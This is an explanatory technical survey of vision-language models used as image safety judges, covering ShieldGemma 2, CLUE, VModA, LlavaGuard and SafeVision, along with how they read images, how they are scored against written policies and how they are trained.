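# Vision-Language Models as Judges of Whether an Image May Be Shown to a User

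## Deciding whether an image may be shown

An image judge is an AI model that looks at a finished picture and decides whether a product may show it to a user. Developers build these judges from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. When a user types a request, an image generator draws a picture or a search tool finds one, and the judge returns a verdict of "show" or "withhold" before the user sees it.

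Suppose a user asks for an oil painting of a field hospital in the middle of a battle, and the generator produces surgeons, stretchers and a good deal of blood. Before showing the painting, the product passes it to a second model with a written rule and a fixed instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the image violates the policy. The rule might be the one on violence from Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an image judge that anyone can download. It forbids "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence" and gives excessive blood and gore as an example. The user sees the painting if the model answers "No" and a notice if it answers "Yes". Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, timed ShieldGemma 2 at about 134 milliseconds, so the user would hardly notice the wait. ChatGPT's pictures go through a check of this general kind, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT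 Images 2.5 System Card*.

Two careful people could disagree about whether the blood in an image of a field hospital is "gratuitous", but the judge must output a one-word answer.

### What goes in and what comes out

The judge always receives an image and, in the systems relevant here, a policy, which is the set of written rules it applies. Song and colleagues argue that whether an image is acceptable depends on both the image and the policy in force. For example, one of their policies permits nudity in medical or educational contexts, and another, written for families, blocks it everywhere. A judge would be correct to allow a photograph of an unclothed body from an anatomy course under the first policy and to block it under the second.

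Some judges also receive the user's request, including any picture the user uploaded. NVIDIA's tutorial *Add Multimodal Content Safety Using a Vision Model* pairs one photograph of a handgun with two questions. The harmless one is about the color of the surface under the gun, and the other is about how to use the item in the photo to get a higher salary without working hard. The tutorial's judge screens incoming messages, but the right verdict on an outgoing image can also depend on the request. ShieldGemma 2 receives only the image and one rule, and its developers put conversations outside its scope, so its verdict could not take into account whether the user wanted the field hospital for a history lesson.

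Judges vary more in what they return, but all return at least a verdict. Many add a category, so that the operator knows which rule the image broke. NVIDIA's prompt, for example, requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and the violated categories on the second. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a function that takes an image and a set of rules and returns a label and a list of broken rules. A judge may also return a score, which lets the operator choose how sure the judge must be before the product withholds an image. The judges trained for *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sort each case into one of five ordered levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, and also compute a continuous risk score. Finally, a judge may state its reasons. ShieldGemma 2's developers used half of its training examples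 to teach it to answer only Yes or No, and the other half to teach it to give a label with a short rationale.

### Checks that resemble an image judge

A prompt filter checks the user's words before any image is generated. Blocking a request at this stage saves the compute needed to generate the image, but the filter can't check the image itself. *VBench++* (2024), a benchmark for video generators, warns that harmless-looking prompts can still lead to unsafe images. OpenAI runs prompt checks and an output check in the same product and measures them separately.

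A generator can also be trained to decline requests itself. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* calls this endogenous safety, as opposed to the exogenous safety that a separate classifier provides. Instead of refusing outright, the generator may return a tamer image. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), training led that product's "thinking" mode to do this for many bad requests. An operator can edit a judge's policy in an afternoon, but changing a generator's trained behavior generally takes more training.

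Other models grade image quality, including whether the picture matches the prompt, the lettering is legible, and the hand has five fingers. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* lists output verification among the features of the same thinking mode, which OpenAI presents as a way to improve the final image. A flawless image of something forbidden would pass such a check. *VBench++* therefore assesses safety separately from quality. It runs three dedicated detectors on each frame, counts a frame as unsafe if any of them flags it, and counts a video as unsafe if more than half of its frames are.

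### How a vision-language model reads an image

A language model converts tokens, which are short pieces of text, into lists of numbers called vectors. To let it handle a picture, developers put another network in front of it that converts the picture into vectors of the same shape. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) summarizes the process as encode, reason, decode.

ShieldGemma 2 is a retrained version of Gemma 3, an open Google model whose design is public, so it is possible to follow the painting through. Software first resizes it to a square of 896 by 896 pixels. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out what happens next:

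1. The model cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches.
2. A vision encoder with about 417 million parameters turns each patch into a vector. Every patch influences the vectors of the others, so a patch of red beside a bandage can come out differently from the same red in a sunset.
3. Averaging over neighboring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens. Each stands for an area of 56 by 56 pixels.
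4. A final multiplication brings each visual token to the width that the language model expects.

The 256 visual tokens then sit in the prompt next to the words of the policy, and the language model processes them together. It produces text in the ordinary way, by assigning a probability to every possible next token given everything before it. For a Yes-or-No judge, the first token of the answer is the verdict. ShieldGemma 2's developers read a score from the same place:

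$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

*LL* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word, and the developers set *T* and *α* by hand. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with other words sharing the rest, then with *T* at 1 and *α* at 0 the score is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. Raising either *α* or *T* moves the score toward 0.5; an *α* of 0.1, for example, lowers it to 0.70. The formula doesn't guarantee that three in four images with a score of 0.75 break the rule, so someone has to test whether the scores are calibrated.

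Reducing 4,096 patches to 256 tokens saves computing time, but resizing images to a fixed square loses detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that text can become unreadable and small objects can disappear when the original is very large or far from square. That seems a real weakness for a judge, since the offending part of an image may be a badge or a line of print. To address this, Gemma 3 cuts such images into several crops and encodes each one, though operators can switch this off for speed. Gemma 4 accepts images of varying proportions, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five settings for the maximum number of visual tokens, from 70 to 1,120.

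### The fixed-category classifiers that came before

Automated image checks predate the use of vision-language models as judges. The earlier ones were small classifiers that sorted images into categories their developers had chosen in advance. Several relied on CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that represents images and sentences in a shared space, placing an image close to a sentence that describes it.

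Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built Q16 to help people document image collections. They named it after a standard questionnaire's question about whether a dataset contains offensive or upsetting material. Using 962 images that people had rated as morally negative and 712 rated positive, they adjusted two text vectors until one was close to the negative images and the other to the positive ones. A new image gets the label of the nearer vector. They intended Q16 to flag too many images rather than too few, with humans reviewing the results. Other researchers later used it to check the output of image generators.

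NudeNet, trained on about 160,000 automatically labeled pictures, separates sexually explicit images from the rest. The NSFW ("not safe for work") detector from LAION, a group that publishes large image datasets, does a similar job with a small network on top of CLIP. The safety checker in Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, comes closest to a modern output check. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), it compares each new picture with 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and blocks the picture if it is too close to any of them. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an edit to the generator's public documentation, describes the concepts as hard-coded and deliberately hidden. When the checker blocked a picture, the user got a black one instead, as Boykis (2022) found when illustrating a blog post.

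The classifiers covered only some kinds of unsafe image. Qu and colleagues compared them on 11 categories from an OpenAI content policy, but could score NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion checker only on sexual images. Q16 covered nine categories, but not sexual content, so researchers often ran it alongside NudeNet. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) used both after rejecting Stable Diffusion's own checker, whose false-positive rate was too high for the project's purposes, though acceptable for warning users.

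Adding categories would not let these classifiers account for where an image will be shown. NudeNet takes only an image as input, and the labels in its training data determine its policy, so it gives the anatomy photograph the same score for a medical school as for a children's site. To change the policy, a developer would have to collect and label new pictures and retrain the model. The Stable Diffusion checker is slightly more flexible because someone could swap its concepts, but closeness to the word "nude" cannot express an exception for medical teaching. None of these classifiers takes the user's request as input either.

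A vision-language model accepts both as ordinary text, though it may not follow the policy it is given. Price and speed were the early obstacles. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, to classify 1,000 images.

### Measuring a judge

Suppose 100 images reach a judge and 10 of them are violating, meaning that they break the policy according to whatever labels the test treats as correct. These invented results are enough to define the basic measures:

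| | Judge withholds | Judge shows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Permitted images | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all images that are violating: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of violating images that the judge catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of permitted images that the judge withholds: 9 of 90, or 10%. Each of those nine is a false positive.
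- **Precision** is the share of withheld images that really are violating: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because this judge gets 89 of 100 images right, while a judge that showed every image would get 90. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. This judge's F1 is 0.59.

There is also some early evidence that a written policy improves F1. When Qu and colleagues told GPT-4V only to classify images as safe or unsafe, it scored 0.61. With two prompts that defined unsafe content, it scored 0.68 and 0.71.

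Precision and F1 depend on how common violating images are, so scores from a test set do not carry over to a product where such images are rarer. In ShieldGemma 2's internal test sets, the share of violating images ranged from 32% to 67%, depending on the policy.

If a judge returns a score, the operator also has to choose a threshold above which the product withholds an image. Lowering the threshold catches more violating images but also withholds more permitted ones. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) illustrates one simple choice, which is to block the top-scoring 5% of 40,904 images scored for sexual content. This kind of threshold fixes how many images the product withholds, about 2,000 here, regardless of how many break a rule.

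Two judges can also differ in how they trade missed violations against false flags. On hateful images, Q16 missed 31% of the violating ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Q16 had the higher F1 score, 0.53 against 0.42. A platform mainly concerned with missed hateful images might still have preferred GPT-4V, and Qu and colleagues suggest that misses may be the more important error for platforms.

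## Checking a picture against written rules

The cheapest image judge is a general vision-language model with a prompt that contains the policy and then asks whether the picture breaks the rules. Researchers call this zero-shot use because it involves no training on labeled examples of the task.

The verdicts are often poor, and their accuracy depends on the rules. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model received generated pictures of violations and the text of rules from four real rulebooks. On New York City's building-site rules, seven of the eight models caught more than 80% of the violations. On Meta's Community Standards, which cover what people may post on its platforms, the best model caught 27%. A catch counted only if the model named the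 right rule, so some of these misses may be pictures that the model found objectionable but matched to the wrong rule.

### Why the plain question works badly

Wang and colleagues at Meta and Rutgers University found the same problem with 2024 models. When they put a 14-rule policy into a single prompt, InternVL2-8B, a small open model, caught only 32% of the violating images in their test. They blame vague rules, long rules and biases in the models.

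When a rule is vague, such as one against "sexual content", some of the judge's apparent errors are disagreements about what the rule means, as with the word "gratuitous" in the field hospital case.

Models also misapply long rules. One rule in the policy forbids images of people or animals with "visible, bloody injuries that indicate imminent death". A 72-billion-parameter model applied it to a picture in which nobody was close to dying. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, got a complex rule wrong ten times out of ten, but answered correctly when the team asked about a single condition from that rule. Newer models still make mistakes with complex rules. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test built from platforms' published moderation policies, the hardest task was working out how rules relate to one another, and the best of ten models scored 64.8 out of 100.

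The biases are less obvious. A model's answer depends partly on the wording of the question, whatever the picture shows. When asked about injuries indicating imminent death, InternVL2-76B, a larger model from the same family, gave "Yes" a probability below 50% even for many pictures that did show them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such scenes were rare in its training data. Models can also be biased towards "yes". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, a 2026 paper, measures this "yes-bias" with pairs of nearly identical prompts, one of which should get a "yes" and the other a "no", so any surplus of yeses is easy to see.

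*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how strongly the text of a question pulls each answer toward what the model would have said without the image. For example, a model asked the color of a green banana may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. Across nine open models, accuracy was 96% for the tenth of answers with the least pull and 15% for the tenth with the most.

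Other parts of the picture can mislead a model too. InternVL2-8B reported a slit throat on an animal whose throat was intact, apparently because of blood on the ground and on its legs. A bare chest could raise a model's score for bare buttocks on someone wearing trousers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found the same sort of error in harmless pictures, with leading models failing to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas-like logo. Removing the backgrounds raised the models' average counting accuracy by 21 percentage points.

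Kim and colleagues looked for both kinds of bias in a moderation setting. They paired pictures with Meta rules that, according to the labels, the pictures did not break. When a picture showed blood or injury, a model using the plain question reported a violation in 20% of the pairs. The wording of the rule had an even larger effect. The model reported a violation in 53% of pairs with the rule on dangerous organizations, but in only 3% with the rule on adult sexual exploitation. Some of these reports may have been correct, since a picture made to break one rule can easily break a second.

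### How CLUE reaches a verdict

In January 2025, Wang and colleagues published CLUE, a method that tries to deal with each of these problems without training a model. The example below uses CLUE to check the oil painting of a field hospital against the rule about imminent death. The painting's scores are invented, but the thresholds are CLUE's own.

**Rewriting the rules.** Before any picture arrives, a language model rates each rule from 1 to 10 for objectivity and revises any that score below 9. In the original policy, seven of the 14 rules scored below 9. The rule on injuries that "appear shocking" scored 7, and the model removed those words. A rule against showing people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way" scored 6. The model changed it to prohibit legs spread "by an angle exceeding 90 degrees", a threshold the operator can change. The ratings are slightly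 inconsistent. The rule against showing someone taking a shower or bath scored 10 before the process and 9 after it, although its wording had not changed.

**Dropping irrelevant rules.** CLUE checks one rule at a time, which would be slow if every picture had to go through the whole policy. It first uses CLIP, a model that places matching images and sentences close together, to compare the picture with each rule, and skips any rule whose similarity to the picture is 0.22 or less. For the painting, CLUE would probably keep the rules on injuries and skip the one on kissing.

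At that setting the filter removes 67% of the rules, leaving four or five per picture on average. It also discards 3.4% of the rules that pictures break. A picture whose broken rule is discarded can still fail under another rule, but otherwise CLUE will show it, however good the vision-language model is.

**Splitting a rule into preconditions.** A language model breaks each remaining rule into simpler conditions, all of which must hold for a picture to violate it. This happens once per rule, and CLUE then reuses the result for every picture. The injury rule becomes:

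1. People or animals are visible.
2. The body has visible, bloody injuries.
3. The injuries seem to cause imminent death.

The painting clearly meets the first two. The verdict depends on the third.

**Scoring each precondition.** CLUE asks the vision-language model whether the precondition holds and looks at the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

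This is the ShieldGemma 2 score without its two adjustable constants. *SafetyPairs* (2025), which tests general models on pairs of safe and unsafe images, reads out answers in the same way. The language bias makes *s* > 0.5 a bad test of whether the precondition holds.

**Correcting the score.** CLUE asks the same question again with the image removed, which gives a second score, *s₀*. This is roughly what the model would guess from the wording alone. CLUE then compares the two:

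$$\text{the precondition fails if } s - s_0 < -0.3\,s_0$$

$$\text{the precondition holds if } s - s_0 > 0.8\,(1 - s_0)$$

Suppose that *s₀* is 0.2. The first line becomes *s* − 0.2 < −0.06, so the precondition fails if the score with the image is below 0.14. The second becomes *s* − 0.2 > 0.64, so it holds if the score is above 0.84. Anything in between stays undecided for now. The thresholds move with the model's prior guess:

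| Score without the image | Precondition fails below | Precondition holds above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.804 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The lower threshold moves a long way and the upper one hardly at all. If a model rates imminent death as very unlikely (*s₀* = 0.02), a picture that scores 0.3 is no longer dismissed, as it would be with a cutoff of 0.5, but it is still far from counting as a violation, so the correction mainly leads to a further check. If a model tends to answer yes (*s₀* = 0.9), a score of 0.6 would pass a cutoff of 0.5, but CLUE rejects it.

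**Removing the object in question.** Say the painting scores 0.45 on the third precondition, with an *s₀* of 0.2. This result is undecided, so CLUE checks whether the rest of the picture is biasing the score. An object detector finds the wounded man, the subject of the precondition, and CLUE scores the painting again without that region. If the score drops by more than 0.6, the evidence was in the region and the precondition holds. If the painting still scores 0.35, most of the original score came from elsewhere, perhaps from the blood on the floor, and the precondition remains undecided.

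This test can only add violations. In the published algorithm, a score above the upper threshold decides the case before the test runs, so the test can't overturn a confident mistake like the slit-throat one. Its measured benefit is also small. On InternVL2-8B, it raised recall from 90.5% to 91.2% and slightly reduced the number of cases left for the last step.

The model reasons in writing only about preconditions that the scores could not settle. It works through each one step by step, then condenses its reasoning into a short verdict with a reason. InternVL2-8B needed to do this about 1.2 times per image.

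CLUE took 22 seconds per image with InternVL2-8B on one data-center GPU and 102 seconds with InternVL2-76B on four. Few users would wait that long after the picture is ready. Wang and colleagues propose using CLUE to label images for training a smaller, faster judge, which seems a more realistic role.

### How well it did on its own test

To test CLUE, the team built an image collection called Objective Safety Bench (OS Bench). A language model expanded short descriptions into varied prompts, and an image generator drew pictures from them. For each of the 14 rewritten rules, the team kept 40 to 60 violating images and as many "borderline safe" ones, about 700 of each in total. The table compares CLUE with the plain approach of putting all 14 rules into one prompt and asking for a Yes or No.

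| Model | Recall, plain prompt | Recall, CLUE | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.7% | 88.9% | 68.0% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.3% | 91.2% | 65.9% | 87.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 80.0% | 93.6% | 66.6% | 86.2% |
| InternVL2-76B | 79.7% | 95.9% | 85.5% | 94.8% |

The smaller models gained most in recall. With CLUE, a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters did about as well as a 76-billion-parameter model did with the plain prompt. Going by the figures, CLUE wrongly withheld about 6% of the safe images when used with the largest model.

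Most of the gain on InternVL2-8B came from correcting the scores for the model's biases. Without that step, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 66.6%, only 0.7 points above the plain prompt's 65.9%. Splitting rules into preconditions mattered less, adding 4.7 points on InternVL2-8B and 4.0 on the LLaVA model.

The gains were also uneven across rules. CLUE raised InternVL2-76B's accuracy from 54% to 97% on kissing with teeth exposed and from 66% to 91% on kneeling with an open mouth. A model is unlikely to guess such odd, specific prohibitions from a general sense of what is inappropriate, and they depend on small details. The plain prompt did better on bodies in decay (95% against 87.5%) and slightly better on imminent death (100% against 96%), the rule that Wang and colleagues use to explain why preconditions are necessary. CLUE may have faced stricter grading here, because it had to name the right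 rule while the plain prompt only had to answer "Yes". Still, an operator with a capable model and a short policy about gore might not gain much from CLUE.

Rewriting the rule on legs produced the most striking result. The model was right on 74% of images when the rule used the word "suggestive" and on 98% when it specified 90 degrees. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the rewrite. The published descriptions behind the violating images mention an angle of more than 90 degrees, so the correct answers seem to have been based on the precise rule even when the model was given the vague one. The safe images also don't look very borderline, since their descriptions include a person standing casually in swim trunks by a lake and another sitting cross-legged in a park.

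The same people designed CLUE, wrote the rules and made the pictures. Every picture is synthetic, and the policy covers only sexual content and gore, with nothing on hate, self-harm or text inside images. The models all date from 2024. The 95.9% is good evidence that CLUE can apply precise rules to pictures made to match them, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real product.

### CLUE on other people's rules

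Kim and colleagues provide a useful outside test, with a newer model and rules that neither team wrote. They rebuilt CLUE around Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model from 2026, and used GPT-5.4 to rewrite and split the rules. Their pictures are synthetic too. They also had a competing method to promote, called GuardEn, so their version of CLUE may not be the best possible one. The scores are F1, multiplied by 100:

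| Rulebook | Plain prompt | CLUE | GuardEn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food safety code | 45.4 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| New York building code | 78.6 | 72.1 | 86.4 |
| Meta Community Standards | 26.6 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| UK advertising code | 57.1 | 44.2 | 74.9 |

CLUE more than doubled the plain prompt's score on Meta's rules, which are the closest of the four rule sets to what an image judge in a consumer product would apply. It also scored higher than the plain prompt, 70.8 to 57.7, on an existing test set from another group. But the plain prompt scored higher on the rules for building sites and advertisements.

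The complexity of the rules probably explains the advertising result. When Kim and colleagues sorted the advertising rules by complexity, CLUE scored 78.5 on the simplest third and 27.1 on the most complex, while the plain prompt did better on the complex rules than on the simple ones. They argue that a flat list of preconditions loses the logic that connects the parts of a rule. For example, a British rule on gambling advertisements now forbids anything with strong appeal to children unless the advertiser has taken steps to limit that appeal. A judge that checks for a cartoon mascot but ignores the exception will withhold advertisements that the rule allows.

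GuardEn keeps that structure by turning a rule into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". It then checks each condition against the objects, text and spatial relations found in the picture. This takes roughly 9 to 12 seconds per image, which is still slow for a waiting user.

CLUE's advertising score rose from 44.2 to 68.1 when Qwen 3.5 27B replaced Gemma, so the method alone does not explain the low score with Gemma.

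### What a checkable rule leaves out

Meta presumably uses the 90-degree limit on the angle between a person's legs only as a proxy for "suggestive", because a model can check an angle more reliably. The rule excludes a synchronized swimmer doing the splits but allows an 80-degree pose that almost anyone would call suggestive. The operator can change the limit, but no angle will make the rule match what people consider suggestive.

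The shower rule shows the same problem more clearly. It was among the most objective rules in the original policy, yet it would withhold a soap advertisement or a picture of a parent bathing a baby. A high objectivity rating means that people can agree on whether a picture breaks the rule, not that the rule forbids the right pictures.

Wang and colleagues answer that a subjective idea can be divided into several objective ones, and their policy addresses sexual content in nine different ways. This narrows the gaps but makes the policy longer. It is unclear how much error remains, because OS Bench takes its labels from the rewritten rules. Measuring that error would require asking people which pictures are suggestive and comparing their answers with the verdicts.

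There is still a good case for some rewriting. Of the mistakes Kim and colleagues examined in splitting the advertising rules, 86% were conditions containing loose words such as "large" or "many". Splitting a vague rule produces vague pieces, but a person can read and repair them. For example, restoring one missing condition to a rule about undisclosed advertising raised its F1 score from 1.3 to 100.

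But careful splitting does not help with every rule. It reduced GuardEn's false reports from 40% to 3% under Meta's rule on hateful conduct, while they rose from 2.8% to 8.2% under the rule on violent and graphic content. Perhaps the plain prompt already handled graphic violence well, as it did with imminent death in CLUE's test.

It also seems possible to split a rule without reducing it to measurements. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied images that look harmless but help someone do harm, such as fabricated records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. A list of body parts and angles would not catch these. In their method, the model checks whether the picture has relevant content, whether the harm is substantive, whether the picture supports that harm, and then whether some context makes it benign. Deciding what counts as "substantive" takes judgment, but compared with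 a single question under a general policy, the method raised recall from 50% to 80% with a small Qwen model and from 63% to 91% with GPT-5.4.

Neither approach withheld any of 200 harmless images, and the split version averaged 1.57 model calls per image. The general policy was organized by topic rather than by what an image could be used for, so part of the gain may come from more relevant questions rather than from splitting them. Still, the result suggests that an operator can get much of the benefit of preconditions while keeping words like "suggestive" where no measurable substitute is acceptable.

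### VModA: broad rules and a closer look

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, left the rules broad and focused on examining the picture. Their system, VModA, inserts the type of image, such as "meme" or "school scene", and the rule into a fixed prompt. For pornography, the rule is that the image must not contain any. To adapt the system to a new policy, its operators replace that sentence with the new rule, which they don't need to rewrite or split.

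VModA then looks for details that a model might miss at normal size. It sharpens and enlarges the image, and other models label the objects and draw boxes around them. For each region, the judge receives the whole picture with the region marked and an enlarged copy beside it. Bao and colleagues include both views because a model given only the crop tends to guess at what lies outside it. CLUE zooms in only on the object named in a precondition, and only if that object fills less than 1% of the picture.

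If the earlier checks find no violation, the model describes the picture in three layers: the objects, what they are doing, and any symbolism or other implied meaning. It checks each description against the rule, and a separate language model reviews all three descriptions together with any text in the image. A violation at any stage is enough to withhold the picture.

On a set of pornographic and neutral images, VModA raised the accuracy of MiniCPM-V, a small model, from 49% to 96%. However, 77% of the plain model's errors were refusals to judge the picture. VModA gets around this by collecting ten answers and having a language model merge the useful ones. The gains were much smaller for the two models that rarely or never refused. GPT-4o rose from 92.7% to 98.5%, and LLaVA from 89.6% to 90.2%. A large part of VModA's advantage on pornography therefore comes from getting an answer rather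 than from recognizing more in the picture. Hateful memes remained difficult, with GPT-4o reaching 69% on one set and 74% on another.

Withholding a picture after a single adverse finding can also block acceptable pictures. In one collection of protest photographs, VModA flagged 8% to 30% of those rated zero for violence, depending on the model. Bao and colleagues attribute some of these flags to racist text or symbols, which the ratings did not cover.

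Bao and colleagues also swapped rules between two collections to test whether the verdicts would change accordingly. With GPT-4o, VModA flagged 95% of school bullying images under a strict rule about schools and 68% under a looser rule about violence meant to shock. That is roughly what an operator would want, since the second rule permits more. Under the school rule, VModA still flagged 87% to 96% of violent protest images, depending on the model. Bao and colleagues count these as correct because the images are violent. But the rule concerns violence "in a school setting or involving students", so unless most of the protesters were students, the models seem to have based their verdicts on the violence and given little weight to the rest of the rule.

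## Models trained as image judges, and what happens when the rules change

A developer can train a model specifically to judge images instead of prompting a general one. Trained judges are much faster than CLUE. Some return a verdict in under a tenth of a second, while CLUE needed at least 22 seconds per image. They can also catch far more violating images than they did before training, as long as the policy stays the same. But training can teach a model to apply one particular policy whatever the prompt says, which makes the rules harder to change.

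### How training works

Each training example consists of an image, the text of a policy and the answer the model should give. The answer follows a fixed format so that software can read it.

The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make the correct answer more probable, one token at a time. It minimizes this loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{image, policy, earlier tokens})$$

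Here *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the correct answer. When "Unsafe" is the correct word, it adds 1.61 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9. If every example contains the same policy, the model can reduce the loss without using the policy.

Newer judges often go through reinforcement learning afterwards. The model writes several answers of its own to the same example, a program rewards those with the right verdict, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The judges below use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward *rᵢ* with the rewards of the whole group:

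$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If six of eight answers are right and earn 1, while two are wrong and earn 0, each right answer gets a score of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training therefore discourages each of the rarer wrong answers more strongly than it encourages each right one. If all eight are right, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the example.

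### LlavaGuard: nine categories that an operator can switch off

Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, describe an open judge whose policy has nine categories:

- hate, humiliation and harassment
- violence, harm or cruelty
- sexual content
- nudity
- criminal planning
- weapons or substance abuse
- self-harm
- animal cruelty
- disasters or emergencies

A tenth label, "not applicable", covers everything else. Each category lists what an image "should not" contain and what it "can" contain. The violence category, for example, forbids images of people "planning or engaging in violence" but allows discussion of violent historical events. The painting of a field hospital could fall under either list.

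An operator can edit these lists. Where cannabis is legal, the operator could move the line about promoting it from "should not" to "can". To switch off a whole category, the operator removes its restrictions and writes that the category "is declared as non-violating" and that any content of this kind is allowed.

LlavaGuard returns a rating of "Safe" or "Unsafe", followed by a category and a rationale. Because the model generates the rating first, the rationale can't influence it.

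The team started with the Socio-Moral Image Database, a collection made for research on moral reactions. It had plenty of violence but hardly any sexual content, so they added pictures from Google and Bing until each category had at least 100. People gave every picture a category and one of four ratings, from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe". For the verdict, the four ratings are reduced to safe and unsafe.

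To teach the model to read the policy, the team took pictures that broke a rule, switched off the relevant category in the prompt and changed the correct answer to "Safe". These examples, which they call policy exceptions, could on their own teach the model that any switched-off category means "Safe". Other examples therefore switch off up to three categories that the picture does not violate and keep the answer "Unsafe".

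The finished set has 5,466 examples, about 40% of which use an altered policy. People supplied the ratings and categories, but a 34-billion-parameter model wrote the rationales after seeing the correct answers. For policy exceptions, the model described the picture in two sentences, and the team added a standard statement that the policy allows the picture's category.

Training took less than four hours on five data-center GPUs. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version with the general model it started from and three other systems on 824 test examples. Llama Guard 3 Vision is Meta's judge for conversations about images, and ImageGuard was built to judge images. The last two columns are derived from the scores Helff and colleagues published.

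| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Policy exceptions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llava-OneVision-7B (before training) | 29% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| ImageGuard | 83% | 41% | 17% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 91% | 10% | 89% |

Training roughly tripled recall and slightly increased false positives. A high score in the exceptions column can be misleading, because a judge that calls every image safe gets every exception right, and Llama Guard 3 Vision called nearly every image safe. ImageGuard, by contrast, usually kept withholding images that the edited policy allowed. Its accuracy also barely changed with the policy in the prompt, at 70% with its own and 71% with LlavaGuard's.

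LlavaGuard's 89% is a good result, but it covers only one kind of change. Every exception removes a rule the model was trained on. The test has no new categories and no rules stricter than those in training.

Three of the team's colleagues also each reviewed LlavaGuard's answers on 105 images. They agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the rationales, though they saw the model's answer before judging, which probably raised agreement. In a test closer to checking a generator's output, LlavaGuard flagged 20% of 11,000 images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from prompts chosen to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard seems to do more than detect objects, since it classified 36,000 pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, under weapons or substance abuse but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe.

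### SafeVision: a fast mode and an explaining mode

LlavaGuard's standard prompt requires a rationale with every verdict, even if the product needs only a decision on whether to show the image. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a judge with two modes, which an operator selects through the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model took 0.065 seconds per image to return a label alone and 0.313 seconds, almost five times as long, to return a label with an explanation. Both modes averaged 89.1% accuracy on six test sets, each covering one topic such as weapons or smoking.

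Some of the speed comes from turning each category name into a single token, so the model writes its answer in fewer steps. This and similar format changes cut the time per image by 18%.

SafeVision also uses much more training data than LlavaGuard, most of it labeled by machines. A classifier searched 400 million web images for likely violations. Four vision-language models then checked whether each candidate belonged in its category, and the team kept only the images on which all four agreed. They wrote six different question-and-answer pairs for each image, arguing that training on a single repeated question makes a model worse at understanding pictures and following policies.

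Training then proceeds in rounds. After each round, GPT-4o examines the model's mistakes and extends the policy if they involve content the policy doesn't define. SafeVision and three other models vote on which images to keep, and SafeVision's vote gains weight over time. After the rounds end, further training gives the verdict more weight in the loss than the description of the picture. Giving the verdict too much weight made the model worse again. The last step, direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer a correct answer over one of its own wrong answers.

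SafeVision reached 92.0% accuracy on its own machine-labeled test, against 83.4% for GPT-4o. That test excludes pictures on which the four models disagreed, so it is probably easier than real traffic. On a smaller set that the team labeled by hand, SafeVision scored 91.3% and GPT-4o 75.8%. On data from other teams, SafeVision led GPT-4o by 14 points on LlavaGuard's data but by only one on UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues built.

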